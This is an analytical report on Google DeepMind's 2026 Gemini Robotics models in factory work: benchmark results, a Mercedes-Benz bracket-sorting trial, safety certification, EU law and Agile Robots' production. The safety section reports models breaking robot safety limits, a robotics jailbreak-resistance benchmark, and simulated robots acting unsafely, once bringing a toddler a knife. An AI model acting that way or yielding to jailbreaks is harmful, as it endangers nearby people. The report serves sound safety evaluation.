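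If a worker is recognisable in the images, data protection law applies as well. The employer needs a legal basis for filming, and consent is a doubtful basis because an employee may not feel free to refuse. Steering a robot with a camera and storing the images for months to train a model are different purposes, so permission for one does not automatically cover the other. Factories can reduce the problem by pointing the camera only at the bin, deleting frames that show people or blurring faces. Blurring may not be enough if colleagues can tell from the time and place who was on shift.

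German works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a company, must also agree before the employer introduces technical equipment that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. German labour courts apply this rule to any equipment capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't plan to use it that way. The rule would very probably cover a robot that logs which technician stepped in and how long the correction took. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. A works council might accept the cameras on condition that nobody uses the recordings to assess staff.

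For many manufacturers, trade secrets will be the bigger worry. A video of a workstation can reveal an unreleased part, the design of a fixture, the cycle time and the number of rejects. The law protects such information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a factory needs confidentiality terms before it shares any images. It should also settle what happens to the data when the contract ends. Agile Robots could delete a recording, but removing what a model has learned from it is much harder and usually means retraining the model without it.

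Almost none of the partnership's terms are public. The companies have not published the data standards that Chen mentioned in March, or a sample customer contract. The Technical University of Munich and Neura Robotics have been more specific about their joint training centre at Munich Airport. According to idw, a German science news service, they plan to make most of the centre's data available to other robotics researchers, which is much easier to promise for a training centre than for a customer's production line.

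A cautious customer could keep its recordings and use them only for its own robots. Rory Sexton, who runs operations at Agile Robots, told Demaitre that customers who collect enough good data could eventually train their own AI agents. But recordings that stay with one customer cannot improve the model for other customers.

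## What tests of the 2026 models show about factory work

After announcing its partnership with Agile Robots in March 2026, Google DeepMind released new robot models in April, July and November. It published more detailed results than in 2025, including success rates for individual tasks. In November it also reported a trial at two Mercedes-Benz car plants, where a humanoid robot sorted metal brackets with a 96% success rate. This is the best published evidence of what the models can do in a factory. But most production lines would need far fewer failures, and the trial used Apptronik's Apollo 2 rather than a robot made by Agile Robots.

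### The releases from April to November

DeepMind released two embodied reasoning models, which plan and check the work, and three VLA models, which move the robot.

| Model | Released in 2026 | What was new | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | April | Reads gauges and makes better use of several camera views | Any developer |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 30 July | Follows live video, tracks progress and coordinates several robots | Any developer |
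| Gemini Robotics 2 | 30 July | Controls a humanoid's whole body, including five-fingered hands | Early-access partners |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | 30 July | Runs on the robot and adapts to new two-armed robots within hours | Trusted testers |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 10 November | Handles more delicate tasks, works faster and avoids hazards better | Google's robotics partners |

The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026) describes July's access rules, which are much like those of 2025.

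The April model improved skills that a factory robot needs between movements. It is better at judging whether a task has succeeded and at combining views from several cameras, which helps when the arm hides a part from one of them. It can also read gauges and sight glasses, the small windows that show the level of a liquid. DeepMind discovered the need for this skill while working with Boston Dynamics, according to Google's *Gemini Robotics ER-1.6 enhances reasoning to help robots navigate real-world tasks*. A factory robot could use the skill to check the pressure on an old machine that has no digital connection.

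Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) states that ER 2 builds on a newer general model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. ER 2 can plan the next step while the robot carries out the current one, and it uses video instead of still images to detect slips and spills. On DeepMind's test of instrument reading, it scored 65.7%, up from 52.8% for ER 1.6, so it would still misread about one instrument in three.

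Google DeepMind scheduled ER 1.6 to shut down on 31 August, about a month after it released ER 2. Factories often run a robot cell for ten years or more. An integrator who built a cell around ER 1.6 in the spring would have had to replace the planner and repeat the tests before the autumn.

### How well the planner follows the work

To fill a tray from a bin, a robot has to keep track of which step comes next and whether the last one worked. In one of several DeepMind tests of this skill, the model sorted video frames into five stages, from barely started to nearly finished. Google reported in July that ER 2 chose the right stage 57.4% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, and the best competing model outside Google scored 46.2%.

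In another test, the model had to identify the moment of an important event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was 91.3% accurate, and its answers were off by an average of 0.96 seconds. That is good enough to decide when to reach for the next bracket, but much too slow to react to one that jams in its slot. The live version of ER 2 also accepts only one image a second.

DeepMind then tested how well ER 2 directs a person or robot through a task. It scored 74.0% when a person carried out its instructions by teleoperation, 60.0% with a real robot running a VLA model and 42.9% with a simulated one. ER 1.6 scored lower in all three cases. A person can recover from a bad grasp and guess what a vague instruction means, so the planner is probably responsible for much of the remaining 26%, and better robot hands alone would not make the system reliable.

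In the bracket cell, an ordinary program with a sensor in each slot could keep track of the tray. ER 2 would be more useful in a cell where the order changes often or parts arrive in unexpected ways.

### July's results by task and robot

Gemini Robotics 2 was DeepMind's first vision-language-action (VLA) model to control an entire humanoid. The 2025 models controlled only the upper body, for work at a table. In a July demonstration, the Apollo 2 robot walked to a table, picked up a watering can, took a few steps and placed it in a bin on a bottom shelf. DeepMind trained the model with teleoperation, video and simulation. Models still cannot do a wide range of complex tasks without specific training, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*.

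DeepMind used the same trained model on Apollo 2 with two kinds of hands and on the Franka Duo with a Robotiq gripper, as humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* notes. Google DeepMind published a success rate for each task:

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Franka Duo, two-finger grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Franka Duo, two-finger grippers | Collecting sets of different tools | 78.9% |
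| Franka Duo, two-finger grippers | General picking and placing | 74.2% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Picking up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Picking up from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Picking up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% |
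| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Using a dustpan | 32% |

The Franka Duo's results matter most to Agile Robots, which owns the maker of those arms. They look much better than the 63% average from DeepMind's first industrial tests on Franka arms in 2025, but the tasks were different, so comparing the figures does not directly measure progress.

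Even the best of the three would be difficult to use in production. A robot that makes one attempt every 30 seconds makes 960 in an eight-hour shift. At July's success rates, it would fail at about 100 insertions per shift, or about 200 attempts to put together a set of tools.

The robot succeeded more often at insertion than at general picking and placing, even though insertion sounds harder. This may be because an insertion test can use a few familiar parts, while general picking involves many objects in many positions. If so, a factory with a small range of parts should expect a success rate above 74.2%, provided someone trains the robot on those parts.

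The five-fingered hands did worse on most jobs. They were much better at unscrewing a bulb than at screwing one in, because the socket keeps the bulb straight while it is being unscrewed. To screw one in, the robot has to line up the thread itself and hold the bulb at the right angle while turning it. This kind of alignment makes hand work difficult, and assembly involves a great deal of it.

All five SharpaWave results are multiples of 4%, which is consistent with 25 attempts at each task. If DeepMind did make 25 attempts, the dustpan and screwing tasks differ by only one success, which could easily be chance. The difference between 92% and 36% is much too large to be chance.

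The Next Web reported that Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, called true dexterity a distant goal and said that robots learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes. A new factory worker who puts a bracket in backwards may need only one correction, while a robot may need many more demonstrations, followed by another round of training and testing.

### Adapting to a new two-armed robot

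The on-device model is designed to get a new robot working quickly and without a network connection. It combines the techniques of version 1.5, including motion transfer between robots, with Gemma, Google's family of smaller models. Parada said a new two-armed robot typically needs at most 200 examples, which would take a little over three hours to record at a minute each.

DeepMind tested how much the model learned from different amounts of recording on two robots that it had not used in the earlier training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) gives these results:

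| Robot | Model | Success rate with the least data | Success rate with the most data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO101, a small and inexpensive arm | On-Device 1 | 0% | 6.7% |
| SO101 | On-Device 2 | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Dexmate | On-Device 1 | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Dexmate | On-Device 2 | 24.4% | 75.6% |

The new model learns much faster than its predecessor, but a robot described as "adapted" may still fail a quarter to half of the time. At its best success rate, the Dexmate would fail about 234 times in a shift of 960 attempts. A few hours of recording would let an engineer find out whether a job is worth pursuing, but getting the robot ready for production would take much longer.

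Google DeepMind says the on-device model mainly has trouble with tasks unlike those in its training data and with robots that have many independently moving joints. DeepMind has mostly tested it on stationary two-armed robots, which are more like robots at a factory workstation than walking humanoids.

Researchers have also trained the on-device model for humanoid work. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a system in which the model receives images from two head cameras and measurements of the robot's posture, such as the positions of its upper-body joints. The model outputs target positions for the arms and hands, plus a walking speed and direction. A separate controller turns these into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced.

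The model plans movements in chunks of 1.6 seconds, and the robot finishes each chunk before the model plans the next. If a bracket slips early in a chunk, more than a second passes before the model can change the plan. The model's listed inputs, like those of the first Gemini Robotics model, do not include force measurements.

### Version 2.5 on more than 200 tasks

DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 in the laboratory on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Depending on the type of task, success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of a Chinese news site.

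These are relative gains. A 100% increase means the success rate doubled, for example from 40% to 80%, and a 30% increase could mean a rise from 60% to 78%. Working 20% to 30% faster would cut a 30-second task to between 23 and 25 seconds. The savings add up over a shift, but a faster robot with the same success rate also makes more mistakes per hour.

The Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives some of the individual results:

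| Task | Earlier baseline | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

The robots became fairly reliable at several tasks they previously could not do. It is less clear how much the model improved between July and November. Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded at the dustpan task 32% of the time in July, but the baseline for sweeping in November was 0%. DeepMind may have used a different robot, a harder version of the task or an older model for comparison, or the baseline model may never have practised the task.

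The remaining failures mostly involve soft materials or tools that the robot has to keep in contact with a surface. Wiring, seals and hoses would probably cause similar difficulties in a factory. The robot fails to fold trousers six times out of ten, which is hard to reconcile with the "human-level dexterity" that DeepMind advertises on its product page for version 2.5.

DeepMind also changed its development of robot models by using Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose Gemini model. Argon can turn images of a real workplace into a realistic simulation and generate thousands of variations for practice. Combining this practice with real demonstrations helps a robot adapt faster to new places and objects. Argon can also analyze a video of a failed attempt, identify a possible cause, and test a correction in simulation and on a real robot, according to 智东西.

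This could make the data from Agile Robots' customers less important, because DeepMind may need fewer repetitions of each task. But the simulation starts from images of a real place, so access to customers' factories would still be useful.

### Sorting brackets at two Mercedes-Benz plants

DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz ran their trial on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. In a job much like the earlier bracket example, Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts in the order the line needed them and put each one into the right container. Hyundai plans the same kind of parts sequencing for its Atlas robots.

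The embodied reasoning model tracked the whole process, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot worked autonomously and succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网科技.

Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said performance improved considerably after only a few weeks of further training and fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). The small drop is encouraging, but Cardenas gave no figure for it.

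The companies describe the trial as a proof of concept, which means that its purpose was to find out whether the idea could work. They have not published several figures that a factory would need:

- **The number of attempts.** Without it, nobody can tell how precise the 96% is.
- **The duration.** A robot that works for an hour may still overheat, drift out of adjustment or meet an unusual part later in the day.
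- **The cycle time.** A robot that takes two minutes per bracket would be of little use if the line needs one every 30 seconds.
- **The intervention rate.** A person may have had to restart the robot or rearrange the bin between attempts.

It is unclear from the published reports whether the 96% success rate applies to single brackets or complete trays of ten. If it applies to single brackets, a tray would often contain a mistake. If it applies to complete trays, the success rate for each bracket would be about 99.6%. The calculations below assume that one attempt means one bracket.

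### What a 96% success rate means over a shift

At one attempt every 30 seconds, the robot would handle 960 brackets in an eight-hour shift and fail with about 38 of them, or one every 12 or 13 minutes. With a 99.9% success rate, it would fail about once a shift.

One robot that fails about 38 times a shift might be acceptable if a worker is nearby and each correction takes a few seconds. The labour saving disappears when the factory adds more robots. Ten would fail 384 times a shift, or once every 75 seconds, which would keep one person busy all day. At a 99.9% success rate, the same ten robots would need help about ten times a shift.

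Failures also add up when a job has several steps. The chance of completing ten in a row at 96% each is:

0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66

About a third of trays with ten brackets would contain at least one failure. With a 99.9% success rate per bracket, about 99% of the trays would be complete. A wrong bracket can be worse for a car plant than an empty slot, because a worker can see that a part is missing but may fit a wrong one before noticing.

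The robot can reduce the number of failures by trying again, but only if it can detect them reliably. If it noticed every failure and its second attempt also had a 96% chance of success, only about one or two brackets per shift would still be wrong. In Google DeepMind's test with still images, ER 2 judged success correctly 87.7% of the time. If it were that accurate for both good and bad placements in the plant, it would miss about five of the 38 failures and raise about 113 false alarms every shift. A simple sensor in each slot, or a camera program made for these brackets, would probably be more reliable.

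The 96% figure is more reliable if it comes from more attempts. If Apollo 2 succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 99%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 95% to 97%. The smaller trial would therefore be consistent with a robot that fails anywhere from ten to 190 times a shift.

A larger trial would not take long. At 30 seconds per bracket, one robot could make 4,800 attempts in five shifts. Mercedes-Benz may well have unpublished results from a trial of this size, and it would need them before deciding whether to buy the robots.

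Existing factory systems set a high standard. Kim and colleagues' narrow controllers at Neuromeka had a 99.4% success rate, which would mean about six failures in 960 attempts. A factory that changes its brackets every week might still accept some extra failures for a general model's flexibility.

### What carries over to Agile Robots' machines

By early December 2026, the Franka Duo was the only machine from the Agile Robots group with published 2026 success rates for a Gemini Robotics model. Neither company had published any for Diana 7, the Thor arms, the Agile Hand or Agile ONE. The Mercedes trial does not show how well these machines would perform, because the 96% came from another company's robot after weeks of training for that job.

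The evidence applies most readily to a pair of Diana 7 arms with two-finger grippers, because they are similar to Franka's arms. 智东西 reports that version 2.5 supports the Franka Duo. Agile Robots could therefore start with a model that already works on a similar machine, record a few hundred examples and measure the difference.

A fixed pair of arms would also suit the bracket job at Mercedes, unless the bins are spread over a large area. But July's results don't suggest that the arms alone would make the work much more reliable. The Franka Duo scored 74.2% for general picking, only slightly above Apollo 2's 68.4% when picking from a table.

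Thor arms are a less certain case. A factory would often use one alone, while DeepMind has concentrated on two-armed robots.

Agile ONE is closer to Apollo 2, so it would probably share that robot's difficulties with picking things up from the floor and moving its fingers. The Agile Hand has 15 or 16 independent movements, compared with 22 for the SharpaWave hand. Having fewer movements could make the Agile Hand easier to control, but it also limits how the hand can hold an object. Only a test on the hand itself could show which effect is larger.

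Planning should transfer more easily. In July, DeepMind showed ER 2 coordinating Apollo 2 with a Franka Duo. Agile Robots could try something similar with an iw.hub that brings bins and a Diana 7 that empties them. This experiment would not require the partnership, because any developer can use ER 2. When the routes and the order of work are already known, however, ordinary fleet software is likely to be cheaper and more dependable.

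The most useful test for Agile Robots' customers would measure how much more training a learned model needs when the bracket changes shape. If it needs several more weeks, it offers little advantage over reprogramming.

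## Safety and legal requirements in European factories

Each time a factory retrains a model for a new part, such as a bracket, someone has to decide whether the robot cell is still safe. An engineer can check a taught program by running the new movements slowly and watching them, but nobody has an equally good method for a learned model. Robot makers therefore usually leave the model uncertified and add simpler safety functions that they can certify.

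### Why a learned controller is hard to certify

A taught program contains a fixed list of movements. The integrator can find the fastest one, measure how far the arm travels after a stop signal, and place the fence or sensors accordingly. Changing one point in the program affects only the movements to and from that point.

A learned model calculates every movement from new camera images, so an engineer cannot list its movements in advance. A reflection or a sleeve at the edge of the picture could produce a movement that never occurred in testing. Retraining adjusts numbers throughout the network, so improving one grasp may alter the arm's path somewhere else.

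More testing helps, but it can't provide the level of proof that safety engineers expect. Many robot safety functions have to meet "performance level d", which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure. One robot running day and night would take 342 years to do this. A hundred robots would take about three and a half years, and the testing would have to start again after the next retraining.

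Certifiers can analyse how a safety scanner or a brake works, so they don't demand such a trial for either. They know how often the components fail, and they can check that a second circuit takes over when the first one breaks. They cannot yet analyse a large neural network this way.

### A model that proposes and a safety system that limits

In the usual design, the model generates movement commands, and a separate safety controller with its own sensors limits the arm's speed, force and working area. This controller can also stop the arm, whatever the model outputs. The integrator then has to show that the robot cell is safe even if the model outputs the most dangerous movement the arm can make.

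For its on-device model, Google DeepMind recommends adding two layers to the conventional controllers that its first report called for. One is an embodied reasoning model for safety questions that depend on understanding the scene, and the other is a set of safety functions built for each robot's hardware. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places.

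An experiment in *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) supports separating planning from command checking. A language model planned work for a group of robots, and the researchers introduced eight faults. Giving the model a list of the robots' real skills raised the share of planned steps that matched an available skill from 51% to 96%. But neither the list nor extra instructions in the prompt stopped any of the faults. A separate program that checked every command, and could refuse it, stopped all eight without blocking a valid command. Because the experiment included only eight faults, the program's true detection rate could be as low as 68%.

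The certified layer also has gaps. It can detect that someone is too close, but it can't recognise that a bracket is about to enter the welder backwards or identify what the gripper is holding. The edge of a steel bracket could cut a person at a force that might be harmless from a padded arm. The integrator therefore has to control what the robot can pick up or set the limits for the most dangerous object within reach. A reasoning model that refuses to pick up a blade would be a useful addition to those limits.

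### A person steps towards the arm

Suppose a Diana 7 arm is filling trays under the control of a learned model, without a fence. A laser scanner near the floor watches the area around it. Engineers calculate how far away a person must be when the scanner triggers a stop:

S = vₚ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + B + C

Here vₚ is the person's walking speed, normally taken as 1.6 metres a second in safety standards, and vᵣ is the arm's speed towards the person. Tᵣ is the time the safety system takes to react, and Tₛ is the time the arm then takes to stop. B is the arm's braking distance, and C allows for an outstretched hand and measurement errors.

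Take an arm moving at 1 metre a second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, a braking distance of 0.15 metres and an allowance of 0.95 metres. These are illustrative values, not measurements of Diana 7. They give:

S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.95 = 1.84 metres

As the person walks in, both layers respond:

1. At about four metres, the reasoning model may notice the person in a camera image. It can tell the VLA model to pause or to work on the far side of the bin.
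2. At 2.5 metres, the scanner detects the person and the safety controller lowers the arm's maximum speed. If the model asks for a faster movement, the arm doesn't carry it out.
3. At 1.84 metres, the safety controller stops the arm. The gripper stays closed so that the bracket does not fall.
4. When the person has left and the restart conditions are met, the software discards any movements still waiting in the model's last chunk, because the scene may have changed. The model starts again from a new image.

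If the reasoning model misses the person, the robot gets no early warning, but the scanner still stops it in time. If the model works well, the person may never trigger the scanner, and the cell loses less production time.

ER 2 would be a poor replacement for the scanner. Its live version processes one image a second, and a person could come 1.6 metres closer between images. With a reaction time of one second, the same formula gives a stopping distance of about 4.2 metres, even if the model answered instantly and never made a mistake.

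Some cells with collaborative arms allow contact between people and the robot instead of keeping them apart. Torque sensors like those in Diana 7 can help keep a collision harmless, but the integrator needs a certified force limit as well as precise force control, and has to measure contact with the actual gripper and part.

### What DeepMind has measured

DeepMind tests the safety of its models with a family of benchmarks called ASIMOV. According to *ARC* (2026), the three parts of the 2025 version, ASIMOV-2.0, tested whether a model recognized the risk of injury, stayed within the limits of a particular robot body and detected danger developing in a video. The leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, all broke the stated limits at least 30% of the time when they had to account for the robot's body, physics and images together.

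The 2026 models do much better. Google DeepMind reported these scores in July for following safety instructions and for judging whether a person was within a metre:

| Model | Safety instructions | Human proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |

ER 1.6 was DeepMind's latest robot planner until that month, and it did far worse than general models not built for robots. Robot makers therefore can't assume that a model is safer because its developer specialises in robotics.

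ER 2's 93.0% is a large improvement, but it is far below what a certified safety function needs. If people approach the arm 50 times in an eight-hour shift and the model misses 7% of those approaches, it will miss three or four per shift, which is several hundred thousand times the rate that performance level d allows. The comparison is rough, because some of the errors may be false alarms and the model would usually get more than one image of each person, but neither factor is likely to close the gap.

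Google reported that, in a demonstration, ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. Parada described such a stop as a key requirement of the standards for robots that work near people. Those standards also require the stop to be dependable, but Google DeepMind describes its models' ability to stop for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

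ASIMOV-Agentic, which DeepMind introduced in July, tests the reasoning model as a supervisor of the VLA model. The reasoning model has to refuse unsafe actions, judge whether a task is possible and ask a person for help when it is uncertain. The benchmark includes decisions about the robot's payload and reach (*Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, 2026). If someone asks a Diana 7 to lift a 12-kilogram casting, for example, the model should refuse, because the arm can carry only 7 kilograms.

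Parada named safety as one of the improvements in Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November. This VLA model is meant to avoid hazards in real time, so it might steer around a hand reaching into the bin instead of waiting for the safety controller to stop the arm. That could prevent many unnecessary stops. The integrator would still need the scanner, because the same uncertified model would choose both the original movement and the detour.

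*Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that DeepMind's 99.5% figure for resistance to deliberate misuse is for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 82% for ER 2. It also reports that DeepMind did not present the 99.5% figure as a score on its new ASIMOV-Jailbreak test.

### What the benchmarks miss in a factory cell

A model can answer safety questions well and still behave dangerously when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first by describing the scenarios in writing and then by having the models control a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written version. In the simulation they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers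 designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the results don't show how often failures would happen in everyday use, and Gemini models might do better. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust a safety score based only on text.

DeepMind's tests also use images and video, which makes them more relevant to robots, but they leave out much of what an integrator has to check. ASIMOV-Agentic has no faults that occur at a set moment and no moving disturbances, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, and the existing tests of timely intervention don't measure the whole delay on a real robot. In the bracket cell, that delay runs from when a person steps forward to when the arm stands still.

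*ARC* adds that ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't certify a complete system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A stack of bins may hide a person from the camera in one factory but not in another. The integrator has to find such blind spots on site and measure the stopping distance while the gripper holds the heaviest part.

Agile Robots is also one of several companies integrating Nvidia's Halos safety system into their own safety designs, Ciupek reported in October 2026. Halos combines computer hardware, software and inspection services, and Nvidia first developed it for self-driving cars. The German sensor maker SICK is evaluating it as a way for industrial robots to react to changing conditions outside fixed zones. A scanner with fixed zones slows a robot arm even when someone is just walking past, but a more flexible system could slow it only when the person turns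 towards the arm.

This may matter as much to Agile Robots' customers as a better VLA model, because frequent stops slow down a robot that works without a fence. But integrating Halos does not certify a robot. Ciupek does not say which Agile Robots machines will use Halos and does not connect it with DeepMind's models. The testing company TÜV SÜD is among the firms trying to speed up certification for AI-controlled industrial machines.

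### The rules in December 2026

**ISO 10218:2025** is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, workpieces and surroundings. The 2025 edition includes the earlier guidance on robots that share space with people. It uses the term "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots" because an arm that is safe when holding a foam block may be dangerous when holding a blade.

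The standard is voluntary, but following a recognised standard is the usual way to show that a machine meets the law. It sets detailed requirements for speed limits, force limits and stops, which suits the layered design, but it does not provide a method for certifying a neural network. Walking robots such as Agile ONE need further rules because a humanoid may fall over when an emergency stop cuts its power. The International Organization for Standardization has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance.

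The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive, which still governs machines sold in December 2026. The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This requirement should not apply if a laser scanner and an ordinary safety controller protect people from the arm, because the VLA model then does not perform a safety function. It would probably apply if the manufacturer relied on a learning model to detect people.

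The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a model that keeps learning while it works. It is less clear whether it covers a model that engineers train, test and then freeze, because that model's behaviour changes only when somebody installs a new version. A cautious manufacturer would consult an assessment body before using even a frozen model for a safety function.

Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must also keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. A certified controller can easily limit the movement space. Defining the task is harder, because the appeal of a general model is that workers can give it new tasks. Agile Robots could define the task as moving parts between marked containers, provided the parts are below a certain weight and have no sharp edges. A much broader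 definition would make the risk assessment very difficult.

**The EU AI Act** treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product and the law for that product requires an outside assessment. Duties for high-risk systems include managing risks, checking training data, keeping logs and providing for human oversight. A VLA model might count as a safety component because its failure could endanger people, but under the layered design the model would not normally trigger an outside assessment of the machine.

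In May 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament agreed to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. They also agreed that these duties would no longer apply directly to machinery, and that the European Commission could add corresponding requirements under the Machinery Regulation. The Machinery Regulation is therefore more urgent than the AI Act for a factory planning a robot cell in 2027.

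### Who is responsible for what

| Party | In this partnership | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Google DeepMind | Document its general-purpose models for companies that build on them; meet product safety rules if it sells a model as a safety component |
| Robot maker | Agile Robots | Supply a safe arm with working stop, speed and force functions, and instructions for installing it |
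| Integrator | Krause Automation or another firm | Assess and test the complete cell, including the gripper, parts and model, and apply the CE mark |
| Factory operator | The customer | Use the cell within its stated limits, train workers, inspect the safety devices and keep them in place |

A robot arm sold alone is legally an incomplete machine. Whoever turns it into a working cell becomes the manufacturer of that cell and has to declare that it meets EU law. When Agile Robots sells a complete cell, its group takes on the integrator's duties as well as the robot maker's. These extra duties are a disadvantage of owning Krause, but owning it also lets one group design the arm, the model's limits and the safety system together.

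DeepMind's published terms leave most of the responsibility with its users. In the model card for ER 2, DeepMind tells them not to use the model for safety-critical work, including work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Read literally, that could exclude many factory cells. Agile Robots presumably needs either different terms or an understanding with DeepMind that the card allows a model to move an arm when certified safety functions protect people.

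New EU product liability rules cover products sold after 9 December 2026 and treat software as a product. If a defective model contributed to an accident, an injured worker could have a claim against the model's supplier as well as the robot maker, regardless of what the two companies had agreed.

Retraining can also move responsibility to the factory. Under the Machinery Regulation, a company that changes a machine takes over the manufacturer's duties for that change if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a risk that requires new protective measures. Recording demonstrations for a slightly longer bracket would probably not have this effect if the original assessment allowed for it. Teaching the same robot to handle sharp-edged sheet metal might, even if the training took only an afternoon.

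## Agile Robots since the announcement: production, Nvidia and new capital

By the end of 2026, Agile Robots had humanoid robots in series production, had launched a smaller humanoid with the chipmaker Nvidia, and had raised $500 million, partly from Nvidia. Like Google DeepMind, Nvidia develops models that control robots, so Agile Robots now has two outside suppliers of such models and also trains its own.

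### Humanoid production at Fürstenfeldbruck

Agile Robots builds its humanoids at the Fürstenfeldbruck plant it opened in early 2026. In September Koetsier described production lines where robots assemble other robots, while people still do the work on the hands and the final assembly. Ciupek adds that the finished robots can differ in design.

This division of work makes sense. A humanoid has dozens of motor-driven joints, many of them alike, so a robot with fixtures and taught positions can assemble one after another. Hands contain small parts and thin cables, and final assembly probably requires reaching into a body whose layout may change from one robot to the next. A learned model would be most useful for jobs like these. The plant would be a convenient place to try one because Agile Robots can stop its own line at any time and needs no customer's permission to share the recordings with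 DeepMind.

The plant has capacity for up to 10,000 legged or wheeled humanoids a year, but its actual output is harder to establish. EconoTimes' *Agile Robots Raises $500 Million at $8.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that the company reported no production or shipment totals. *SoftBank leads $500M round valuing Agile Robots at $8.5B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company expected to produce around 2,000 units in 2026 and might double or triple that in 2027. Two thousand would be a fifth of the plant's capacity, or about eight robots per working day.

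Three weeks earlier, Chen had given the same number for different robots and a different year. Reuters' *Germany's Agile to make up to 2,000 humanoid robots with Nvidia* (2026) reports a plan for up to 2,000 small humanoids in 2027. TechNode's *Agile Robots plans up to 2,000 research humanoids through Nvidia partnership* (2026) cites the same interview, gives a range of 1,000 to 2,000, and says production of the small models would start by the end of 2026.

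If both plans are accurate, nearly all of the 2026 robots were full-size, and a 2027 total of 4,000 to 6,000 would include the small ones. One of the reports may instead have the wrong models or years. Koetsier wrote that the company aimed to ship "thousands of units" in 2026, which fits the higher total, but those units could include other kinds of robot.

It is unclear who would buy 2,000 humanoids in a year. Stanciuc names Audi among the manufacturers testing Agile Robots' latest systems, but does not specify the type of robot or the job. Agile Robots (2026) also mentioned Audi and the French software company Dassault Systèmes in a November release about the Nvidia launch. The internship advertisement described earlier refers to a "semi-humanoid" learning to load workpieces into a fixture at an unnamed customer's site. Agile Robots has not published a list of customers that use its humanoids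 in daily production, or said how many stay in its own plants and training facilities.

### One machine in a larger factory

Agile Robots wants to sell complete factory systems, with the humanoid as one component. Koetsier reports that Sexton calls this "the factory is the product". In April, Bergmeier described Agile ONE as a building block in a networked production process. Bettina Schön-Behanzin of Agile Robots said in an interview with Lüber (2026), *The hand must become intelligent*, that arms for specific tasks, mobile platforms and humanoids are all necessary.

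In the bracket factory, an iw.hub would bring the bins and a fixed arm would fill the trays. The humanoid could do the odd jobs in between, such as clearing a jammed feeder or fetching a missing container. Each of these might come up only a few times a day, in a different place, so a separate arm for each would be idle most of the time. But such infrequent jobs also produce few recordings, which makes the humanoid's work the hardest to learn.

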